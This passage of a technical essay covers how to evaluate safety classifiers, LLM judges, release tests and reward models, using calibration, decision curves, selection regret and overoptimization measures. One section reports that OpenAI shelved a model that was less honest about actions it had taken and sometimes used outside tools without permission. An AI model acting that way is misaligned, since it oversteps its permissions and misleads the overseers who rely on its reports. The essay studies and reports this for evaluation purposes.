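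The harm an error does depends on the decision. If a developer has more documents than a training run needs, dropping a harmless one loses little, which justifies a low cutoff for dangerous content. In a release decision, a false alarm means holding back a safe model, which can be a much larger loss.

The rule assumes that each decision is independent of the others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this case from decisions with a quota. If a review team can read 1,000 conversations a day, it should read the 1,000 with the highest scores, so only the ranking matters.

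### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. Classifier A catches 50% of harmful requests and blocks 0.01% of harmless ones. Classifier B catches 95% and blocks 1%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Blocking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 100 | 9,990 | 0 |
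| Accuracy | 99.94% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 250,100 | 34,990 | 500,000 |

Classifier B is the least accurate of the three options, but its errors do by far the least total damage. Accuracy counts every error equally, and harmless requests are so common that most of the errors are false alarms.

Classifier B misses 450 fewer harmful requests than A but blocks 9,890 more harmless ones. B is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm (9,890 / 450). The developer only needs to know whether the true ratio is above 22, not whether it is 300 or 500.

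Only 9% of the requests that B blocks are harmful, compared with 83% for A. Users may find this unacceptable, which would mean that false alarms are worse than the developer assumed. The developer could also send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them, which would make each false alarm less serious.

### Why the score must be a probability

The cost-based cutoff works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the requests with a score of 30% are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the calibration of six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful, and all six models were overconfident.

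Hu corrected the scores by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labeled examples. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With a constant of 9, a score of 99% becomes 62%, and a score of 0.2% becomes 33%. A developer who applied a 0.2% cutoff to Llama's raw scores would therefore answer many requests that were far more dangerous than those scores suggested.

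Temperature scaling leaves every score on the same side of 50%, so Hu found no change in the models' default decisions. Scaling does change decisions at any other cutoff, but choosing the right cutoff for the raw scores would have the same effect as correcting them.

Calibration also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a score is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, but only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real use. If the harmful and harmless requests are otherwise of the same kinds as in the test, the odds of harm at any given score are 999 times lower in real use. A cutoff at a 0.2% chance of harm then corresponds to a score of about 67%.

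A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding what to block. In the example above, a classifier that gave every request a score of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but would block nothing. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the reverse pattern, in which two of the strongest safety classifiers it compared had less reliable confidence estimates than a competitor.

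### Averaging over many cutoffs

A developer who doesn't know the costs can use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probability. If a request has a score of s, and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, two common rules are

Brier score = (s − y)²

log loss = −ln(s) if y = 1, or −ln(1 − s) if y = 0

The average Brier score is twice the average loss from decisions when every cutoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the losses from the two errors are scaled to add up to 1, the best cutoff c equals the loss from a false alarm. A harmless request with score s causes a false alarm at every cutoff below s. Adding up the loss c over all cutoffs from 0 to s gives s²/2, which is half the request's Brier score. The same calculation works for harmful requests.

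Flores and colleagues explain that log loss also averages over cutoffs, but gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. The two scores can therefore rank classifiers differently. Suppose each classifier in the example gives one score to all the requests it flags and another to all the rest, each equal to the true share of harmful requests in that group. Classifier A then has the better Brier score (0.00058 against 0.00092), but B has the better log loss (0.0038 against 0.0046). B does much better at cutoffs below 1%, but these make up only 1% of the range that the Brier score covers.

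Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over plausible cutoffs. A developer who believes a miss is as bad as 100 to 1,000 false alarms would average over cutoffs from 0.1% to 1%. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

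### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to show the result at each cutoff instead of averaging. A decision curve plots net benefit, which for blocking requests is

harmful requests caught − harmless requests blocked × (C_FP / C_FN)

divided by the total number of requests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that researchers compare each model with the default strategies of treating everyone and treating no one. The table does the same for the two classifiers, per million requests. Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

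| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff | Classifier A | Classifier B | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 490 | −49 | −98,900 |
| 22 | 4.3% | 495 | 496 | −44,409 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 500 | 930 | −998 |

If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, using classifier B is worse than having no classifier. Most leaderboards don't include a comparison with flagging nothing. Hu reports, for instance, that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the open models when at most 5% of content is harmful. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 5% of content is harmful, its error rates imply about 12 errors per 100 items, while flagging nothing would cause 5.

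Decision curves also help when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers et al., 2023) describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk but was somewhat miscalibrated, so neither measure alone could show which model doctors should use. Net benefit combines the effects of both. But it describes performance only on the tested population, and the comparison can change if harmful cases become more or less common.

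### Guarantees when the costs are unknown

A company that sells a safety classifier may not know its customers' costs or what actions they can take. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) defines decision calibration for this situation. The company specifies a set of possible cost structures. The classifier is decision-calibrated for that set if customers can use its probabilities to calculate the correct average cost of any decision rule that is optimal for some cost structure in the set.

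Zhao and colleagues prove that this gives each customer in the set two guarantees. First, the customer's best option among these rules is to treat the probabilities as true and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Second, the customer's average loss will match the forecast. Both guarantees apply only to averages over all cases, so an individual decision can still be wrong, and the classifier may still perform badly on one type of request.

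The amount of data needed to calibrate the whole predicted distribution can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that far less data is enough if each decision maker has only a limited number of actions, such as answering, refusing or asking for human review.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good score on one scoring rule does not protect every user of the forecasts. Its example can be applied to a request filter. Suppose half of 100 requests are harmful, and a forecaster gives each one a 0% or 100% chance of being harmful but is right only 80% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A filter that follows the confident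 forecasts makes 10 misses and 10 false alarms, for a total loss of 100, counting each false alarm as 1. A filter that follows the constant 50% forecast blocks everything, for a total loss of 50.

The forecaster's mistake is overconfidence. If it gave scores of 80% and 20% instead of 100% and 0%, every score would exceed the 10% cutoff, and the system would also block everything.

U-calibration error is the most that any decision maker with bounded gains and losses could lose by following the forecasts instead of always acting on the overall rate of harm. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it is at most four times the ordinary calibration error when gains and losses range from −1 to 1. Low calibration error therefore keeps this loss small, but the loss can also be small when calibration error is high, because tiny changes to the forecasts can ruin measured calibration without affecting decisions.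 Checking yes-or-no decisions at each cutoff is enough to estimate U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

Comparing a classifier with the overall rate of harm sets a low standard when harm is rare. In the million-request example, the overall rate is 0.1%, which is below the 0.2% cutoff, so acting on that rate alone means blocking nothing. A low U-calibration error guarantees only that following the classifier will not be much worse than blocking nothing.

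### What a headline score can hide

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, tested safety classifiers on 3,195 user requests, 1,479 of them harmful. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Their own classifier, Iris Content Guard, almost tied on F1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model. They then set each model's cutoff to flag at most 5% or 10% of safe requests.

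| | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default cutoff | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Safe requests flagged at the default cutoff | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests caught, 10% limit | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | 78.6% | 46.6% |

The difference appears when the limit on false alarms falls from 10% to 5%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek write out an argument before giving a verdict, and most of their scores end up close to 0 or 1. A cutoff strict enough to remove a few false alarms therefore also removes many correct detections. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

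The 5% limit is also a choice, and it favors Iris Content Guard. If a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and each miss counts as much as 500 false alarms, the measured error rates under the 5% limit give a weighted error total of about 157,000 for Iris Content Guard and 317,000 for DeepSeek. Without a limit, DeepSeek could use its default cutoff, which lowers its total to about 150,000, slightly less than Iris Content Guard's at any of the three settings in the table. A team with limited reviewing capacity should therefore prefer Iris Content Guard. A team without that constraint has little reason on these figures to prefer either, except that DeepSeek uses about five times as much computation per item.

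Ovalle and colleagues built both the classifier and the test, and they warn that false-alarm rates may differ on real conversations. They advise teams to choose cutoffs using a labeled sample of their own data.

Accuracy can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes more often. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B was 86.4% accurate and gpt-5.4-mini 85.6%. Qwen flagged 19% of benign items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%.

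### Accepting a judge's verdict

Developers often use a language model as a judge to estimate how often another model fails. If the judge detects a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, then

share flagged = s × true failure rate + f × (1 − true failure rate)

A judge that approves every answer is 95% accurate if 95% of the answers are good, but it detects none of the bad ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the gap between s and f, which is zero for this judge.

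*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that detected only about 18% to 22% of failures. A developer can infer almost nothing about the true failure rate from a near-zero flag rate by such a judge. If the judge flags nothing, no statistical correction can recover the true rate, and the developer needs human labels.

If people have checked enough answers to estimate s and f, the developer can adjust the limit instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula

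adjusted limit = f + (s − f) × original limit

Suppose the developer wants a failure rate below 5%, and the judge flags 20% of failures and 2% of good answers. At a 5% failure rate, the judge would flag 2.9% of all answers, so the adjusted limit on the flag rate is 2.9%. A developer who used 5% as the limit instead could approve a model that fails almost 17% of the time.

Judges can also understate differences between models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. That judge would give a model that is 50% accurate an average score of 60%, and one that is 90% accurate a score of 84%. The models would seem to be 24 points apart instead of 40.

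### The satisficer's curse in release decisions

Models that pass a test are on average worse than their results suggest, even if the measured failure rate is unbiased. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this bias for any option that someone accepts as good enough because its estimated value exceeds a threshold. The satisficer's curse can affect a single candidate tested once, unlike the optimizer's curse, which affects the option with the highest estimate.

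Suppose developers release a model only if it fails fewer than 5% of the prompts in a safety test. The candidates' true failure rates are normally distributed around 6% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The test has about 560 prompts, so its results have a standard error of about 1 point. The models that pass have an average measured failure rate of 4.2% but an average true rate of 5.1%, which is above the limit. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

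| Release rule | Candidates released | Average true rate of released models | Released models above 5% | Safe candidates released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% on one test | 24% | 5.1% | 55% | 68% |
| Below 4% on one test | 8% | 4.7% | 34% | 33% |
| Below 5% on each of two independent tests | 11% | 4.7% | 33% | 48% |

The second rule adds a safety margin of 1 point, which comes from the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse. Because the true rates and the test errors have equal variance, the expected true rate lies halfway between the measured rate and 6%, so a measured rate of 4% implies an expected true rate of 5%. The margin makes releases safer but blocks two thirds of the safe candidates.

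A second test with new prompts reduces the share of unsafe releases about as much while blocking fewer safe models, because it provides more information. It also costs more. Neither rule corrects a flaw that both tests share, such as prompts that miss an entire type of dangerous behavior.

Retesting helps only if the developer counts every result. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has a 16% chance of scoring below 5% on any one test. If the developer keeps testing the unchanged model until it passes, the chance of a release within five attempts is 58%.

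The size of the curse depends on the candidates' true rates. If these averaged 2%, nearly all the candidates would pass, and their results would be almost unbiased. Developers therefore need larger margins when most candidates' true rates are near or above the limit.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

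Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools without permission when this might be unsafe.

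Comparing a new model with a released predecessor also introduces bias. The predecessor was released partly because it did well on its tests, so its old results are probably too favorable. In the example above, released models have an average measured failure rate of 4.2% and an average true rate of 5.1%. An equally safe successor would average 5.1% on its first test and appear 0.9 percentage points worse. Testing both models on new prompts removes this bias. There is no public evidence that it affected OpenAI's decision, and it could not explain a large decline.

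A developer that shelves a safe model will probably not discover the mistake, because nobody can observe how the model would have behaved in public use. If it releases a dangerous model, the resulting harm may reveal the mistake. Experience after release therefore gives developers more evidence of limits that are too loose than of limits that are too strict.

### When another test is worth its cost

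The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of deciding now. It is zero if no possible result would change the decision, however much the test would improve the estimate. Vickers and colleagues recommend using it to account for uncertainty in decisions.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would gain 10 if it is safe and lose 40 if it is dangerous, while holding it back gains nothing. Release has a positive expected gain only if the chance of danger is below 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%, so without more evidence the developer should hold the model back. A perfect test would let the developer release the model only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is the most that any test of this model can be worth.

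A more realistic test might detect 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. The probability that the model is safe and passes would then be 0.63, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes would be 0.03. Releasing the model only if it passes gives an expected gain of 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 5.1, so the developer should run the test if it costs less than 5.1.

After a pass, the chance of danger is 4.5%, and releasing the model has an expected value of 7.7. A second independent test of the same quality would raise this to 8.4, a gain of only 0.7. After a failure, the chance of danger is 79%, and a single further test is worth nothing because even a pass would only bring the chance of danger back to 30%, which is above the cutoff. The developer would have to plan for at least two more tests, use a more reliable test or change the model.

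## What to measure instead of held-out accuracy

A team that picks whichever reward model a metric ranks first should judge the metric by what the choice costs. Selection regret is the quality of the policy that the best candidate would have produced, minus the quality of the policy that the chosen candidate produces. Shang and colleagues express it as a percentage of the largest available gain:

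selection regret = 100 × (best gain − gain from the chosen reward model) / best gain

In the 17 PPO runs with RewardBench 2, the best reward model raised the policy's average by 6.6 points, while the one that scored highest on the benchmark raised it by 0.4. Choosing by benchmark score would therefore lose 94% of the achievable gain, a measure called selection regret. Among the nine reward models matched to the policy, selection regret was about 14%.

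Calculating selection regret requires training a policy for every candidate, which is the work a metric is supposed to save. Researchers therefore measure it on one set of candidates to learn which metric to trust on the next set without training more policies.

### Decision accuracy

A related measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of options that a proxy measurement puts in the same order as the true outcome. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used it to test the common practice of choosing training data for a large language model by first training small ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. The true outcome for each collection was the average score of three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests.

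The 25 collections form 300 pairs. Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters put about 240 of the pairs (80%) in the right order. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the small models needed about 2% of the large models' compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

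Decision accuracy depends on how far apart the options are compared with the noise in their scores. If two options truly differ by g points and each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of ordering them correctly is Φ(g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 2 and σ = 2, the chance is 76%. Averaging three runs of each option raises it to 89%.

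Changing the score can help as much as adding runs. Small models solved so few programming problems that counting their successes gave almost no information about which data were better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead averaged the probability the models assigned to the correct solutions, decision accuracy on two coding tests rose to about 80%. The same change did not help on two math tests.

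Decision accuracy has the same weakness as held-out accuracy, because it counts every pair equally. If a measurement ranked the worst of the 25 collections first and ordered the other 24 perfectly, it would still be right on 276 of the 300 pairs, or 92%, but a team that followed it would choose the worst collection.

### What a correlation rules out

Most validations of reward-model benchmarks report a correlation. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest regret that a reported correlation still allows. With K candidates, a Pearson correlation of r rules out no loss at all unless

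1 − r² < 2.92 / K

For the 113 reward models in the best-of-16 test of RewardBench 2, the correlation would have to exceed 0.987 to rule anything out, but it was 0.87. The highest correlation reported for PPE, 0.80 with nine reward models, is also too low.

For example, suppose that 57 of 113 reward models lead to excellent policies and 56 to useless ones. A benchmark scores them all correctly except for one useless model, which it places just ahead of the excellent ones. The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is still 0.98, but the top-scoring reward model produces a useless policy.

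This is a worst case. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, choosing the top scorer gains on average r times as much as choosing with a perfect metric. With 13 candidates, a perfect metric gains an average of 1.67 standard deviations over a random choice, a metric with a correlation of 0.87 gains 1.45, and one with a correlation of 0.4 gains 0.67. The normal model overestimates the gain when errors are concentrated among the top scorers, as they were for PPO with the reward models from a different lineage.

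Viola recommends that benchmark developers publish every candidate's score and outcome, so that readers can calculate the regret of their own decision. If developers publish a single number, the mean maximum rank violation is a better choice than held-out accuracy. For each candidate, this measure takes the largest true gap between that candidate and any other that the metric ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. The regret can be at most K times this average, or half that if one candidate has the highest score outright. In the earlier example with three outputs, reward model Y swapped the outputs worth 6 and 4. The gaps are 2, 2 and 0, so their average is 1.33 and the bound is 1.5 × 1.33 = 2, which equals the regret.

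A good result on a full list of candidates may not hold for a subset. Viola describes a case where using a simulator to choose among six robot policies lost 1.7 points per task, but 14.2 points when only the least favorable pair was available on each task. A team that can only use reward models from its own policy's lineage has a similarly restricted choice.

### Best-of-k curves

A best-of-k curve tests a reward model on the decision it makes in best-of-n sampling. Frick and colleagues draw random sets of k answers to a prompt, let the reward model pick one from each set, and average the true scores of the picks. They repeat this for every k from 1 to 32, using tasks where a program can mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).

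One of their summary metrics is the average squared difference between the picked answer's score and the best score in the set. Because each score is 0 or 1, this equals the share of sets in which the reward model picked a wrong answer when a right one was available. It is therefore the regret of best-of-k, averaged over all values of k.

Once the answers exist, the curve takes little work to compute, since every reward model can score the same answers. But it requires knowing the true quality of each answer, so developers can use it only on tasks with checkable answers unless they pay people to grade thousands of answers.

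Unlike accuracy, the curve can reveal overoptimization. On MBPP-Plus, a coding test, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse outputs as k grew. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs are bad but get the top score, accuracy is 98%, yet the curve peaks at k = 8 and then falls. If only one output in 1,000 were bad, however, the curve would still be rising at k = 32 and would not show the problem that appears at k = 1,000.

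Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the final ratings in their DPO experiment better than the summary numbers from these curves did. They suggest that the curves may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

### The policy's own outputs and the weakest category

In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the average of on-policy accuracy and reward variance predicted early gains from policy gradient training better than either measure alone. To calculate this average, a developer samples several answers per prompt from the policy, has people compare some of them, and scores them all with each candidate reward model. With 1,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt, the developer needs 1,000 human judgments, which can be reused for every candidate. Reward variance alone requires no human judgments and can identify reward models that barely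 distinguish the policy's answers.

The choice of prompts also matters. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

A weakest-category score can reveal a serious flaw that a high average hides. It requires no extra measurement if the benchmark already has categories, and in Frick and colleagues' experiment it predicted the final ratings slightly better than the average score did.

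The advantage disappears on PPE's five checkable tests. If we rescale each test's published accuracies to the same mean and spread, a reward model's average score has a correlation of about 0.55 with its policy's rating, while its lowest score has a correlation of only about 0.3. InternLM2-7B-Reward ordered only 44% of the coding pairs correctly, yet its policy received the third-highest rating of the nine. Perhaps few users of a general chat site noticed its weakness in coding. A weak category should therefore count against a reward model in proportion to how often the policy will meet such prompts and how much harm an error there would do. Checking for weak categories is still worthwhile, as the example of the robot that opened the wrong drawer shows.

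### Distances between reward functions

Some researchers compare a reward function directly with the true one, without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions (2020)* introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. Its calculation begins by removing reward shaping, which means changes to the rewards for individual steps that leave the ranking of policies as it was. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions:

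EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. When a reward model scores only complete answers, removing shaping is the same as subtracting each prompt's average score. The table applies the formula to the three reward models from the first section, weighting the three outputs equally.

| | Scores for A, B and C | Distance from true values (6, 4, 1) | Regret |
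|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 9, 7, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model Y | 3, 4, 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Reward model Z | 6, 1, 4 | 0.60 | 0 |

Reward model Y is closer to the truth than Z but leads to the worse choice. The distance includes errors on all the outputs, while the regret here depends only on which output the model ranks first. Z's error would matter if output A were unavailable, because the system would then choose C over B and lose 3.

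*STARC (2023)* describes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification (2024)* explains how to compute one of them by removing shaping from two reward functions, dividing each by its length as a vector, and halving the distance between them. For complete answers with equal weights, this distance equals the EPIC distance.

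The two approaches differ more in tasks with many steps. EPIC provably bounds the regret of optimal policies. *STARC* uses a stricter definition of regret, which covers the loss from switching to any policy that the proxy reward ranks at least as high. Under that definition, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some such switch would cause a large loss. A small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small worst-case regret under the same definition.

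For language models, these distances have three practical drawbacks:

- They require true reward values, while human labelers usually provide only comparisons.
- The result depends on which outputs the developer includes. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions (2022)* objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.
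- They ignore the scale of the scores. The compressed scores in the earlier example have a distance of 0 from the truth, although training on them took 100 times as long.

EPIC distances predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards performed, even in new environments, but those experiments did not involve language models. Distances are most useful where a trusted reward function exists and training is very expensive. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, faced this situation in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway traffic. They used a simpler measure, the agreement between two reward functions' rankings of 500 simulated histories. On one traffic task they reached 0.90, which means that the two functions ranked about 95% of pairs of histories in the same order. They did not train policies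 to check whether higher agreement led to better behavior.

### Measures of overoptimization

Evaluators can also measure how far a reward model's scores depart from true quality during training. The usual measure, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training (2025)*, is the gap between the average score from the reward model used in training and the average score from a separate reference model. Both scores must be on the same scale.

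This gap is the disappointment defined in the first section, so it can be large even when the reward model chooses the right output. A developer should compare candidates by the true reward, including how high it rises and how far it falls if training continues. The gap is more useful as a warning during a run, because a widening gap means the reward model's scores are becoming less informative.

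Averages can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compare whole distributions of scores. They put the proxy and true rewards on a common scale and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In its standard form, for two sets of scores P and T, it is the square root of

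average similarity within P + average similarity within T − 2 × average similarity between P and T

where similarity is a function that decreases as two scores move apart.

They tested the measure over four rounds of training, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the simulated ground truth. The gap between average proxy reward and average true reward narrowed from round to round. But in every round, the discrepancy between the distributions rose again once the policy moved far from its starting point, fastest in the first round. The averages alone would have made the later reward models look more reliable than they were.

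The discrepancy cannot replace a ranking test, because it does not depend on which output received which score. Reward model Z gave the outputs 6, 1 and 4, the same three numbers as the true values, so its discrepancy is zero even though it swapped the scores of two outputs. A reward model that reversed the entire order would also have a discrepancy of zero.

Measurements taken during training also cover outputs that a best-of-k curve does not. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only 2.5 from the initial policy, while in Wolf and colleagues' first round, the true reward collapsed at a divergence of about 200 in runs with a very weak KL penalty. But each measurement requires a training run, so these measurements are better for monitoring a few candidates than for screening many.

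### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy without training a policy first. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores some errors that their theory predicts will do little harm. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score on the prompt)

The policy's average score is the mean score the same reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy. If a rejected answer scores below this average, training generally makes it less likely, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above the preferred answer. In the invented example below, the average is 0.5 on every prompt.

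| Comparison | Preferred answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total | | | 50% | 75% |

For a weaker policy with an average score of 0.2, the error in comparison 3 would also count, because training could make the rejected answer more likely. The same reward model's harm-aware accuracy would then be 50%.

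A second version gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy is likely to produce. The weight is the product of the answers' probabilities, each adjusted for length because long answers would otherwise count for almost nothing.

To test these measures, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models, for 156 runs. They used ArmoRM as the simulated ground truth for both the accuracy labels and the policies' improvement.

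Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the policies' improvement than plain accuracy did, and choosing by it usually led to lower selection regret. The pattern was similar with a different set of prompts, a different simulated ground truth and a GPT model as the judge. Weighting by probability did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on unlikely answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted poorly.

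The correlations still stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. This is disappointing because the test conditions were favorable, with the metric and the outcome sharing the same prompts and judge. Shang and colleagues suggest that the correlations were weak because rankings contain only coarse information about true quality and benchmarks often lack relevant prompts and answers.

A reward model can also get 100% harm-aware accuracy while ranking the test answers at random, as long as it scores every rejected answer below the policy's average. This could happen if the test answers came from other models and the reward model preferred the policy's own style. Even without such a preference, a reward model that assigns scores at random gets more than 50%, and about 62.5% if the policy's average is the midpoint of those scores. Developers should therefore report plain accuracy alongside harm-aware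 accuracy.

### Pilot runs

A pilot run is a short or small version of the planned training, followed by a test of the resulting policy. Unlike the other measurements, it includes the effects of lineage, reward variance and the training algorithm without requiring a theory of how they interact. The developer can judge the policy with human votes or tasks that a program can check, but should not use the reward model that trained it.

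The developer can save money by training a smaller policy or stopping early. Results from a smaller policy may not carry over, because the best reward model can change with the policy, and a shorter run won't show a later collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a pilot that stopped at one policy's peak would have led to choosing the wrong reward model for a long run. In DataDecide, stopping a large model early predicted the best data about as well as fully training a smaller one with the same compute. No comparable experiment exists for reward models. Because lineage has such a large effect, it is safer to keep the real policy, shorten the run, and continue monitoring the true reward in the full run.

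Human votes can make pilots expensive. The two best policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment were rated 1216 and 1209, so users would prefer the first about 51% of the time. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take roughly 10,000 direct comparisons. The developer would gain little from collecting them, since the two policies are almost equally good. A pilot needs only enough votes to detect differences that would change the decision.

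### Why accuracy is still worth reporting

None of these alternatives is as easy to compute and as widely applicable as held-out accuracy. A policy-dependent metric must be calculated separately for each policy, so 13 reward models and four policies require 52 values instead of 13. The developer may also have to repeat the calculations as training changes the policy.

Accuracy also performed well in some direct comparisons with other metrics. In Frick and colleagues' human-judged experiment, it predicted the result better than any other metric based on human preferences. Metrics that compared whole rankings of language models had almost no correlation with the result. Viola used PPE's checkable tests to compare how well different statistics ranked reward models by their regret when each model picked one of 32 answers. The typical rank correlation with low regret was 0.86 for pairwise accuracy,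 0.66 for the mean maximum rank violation and 0.64 for the ordinary correlation between scores and correctness.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that accuracy also provides some protection against overoptimization in long training runs. A metric based only on fast early progress would favor reward models that later push the policy in the wrong direction.

However, developers could tune a reward model for any published metric, such as high harm-aware accuracy or a wide spread of scores, just as they may have tuned earlier models for RewardBench. Frick and colleagues plan to limit this by refreshing their human comparisons with new votes. A developer can also keep a private set of prompts and use it only for the final choice of reward model.

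### Matching the measurement to the decision

The table lists the best-supported measurement for each decision. Filtering and release involve a cutoff, so they require error rates and the consequences of each type of error instead of a ranking of reward models.

| Decision | Preferred measurement | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Best-of-k curve at the planned n, or accuracy where answers cannot be checked | Answers from the policy and their true quality | Misses errors too rare to appear in the test |
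| Policy training | Accuracy to reject bad candidates, then pilot runs | A training run for each shortlisted reward model | A short pilot can miss a later collapse |
| Filtering | Total cost of errors at the planned cutoff | Labeled examples from real use and an estimate of the costs | Changes if harmful cases become more or less common |
| Release | Failure rate on new prompts, with a safety margin | Tests that played no part in choosing the model | Misses dangers that the tests do not cover |

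The evidence is strongest for best-of-n, where benchmark scores and outcomes agree across more than 100 reward models. For policy training, no study has compared the selection regret from choosing by pilots with that from choosing by accuracy, so the case for pilots rests mainly on the failure of measurements that take less compute.

### A worked budget

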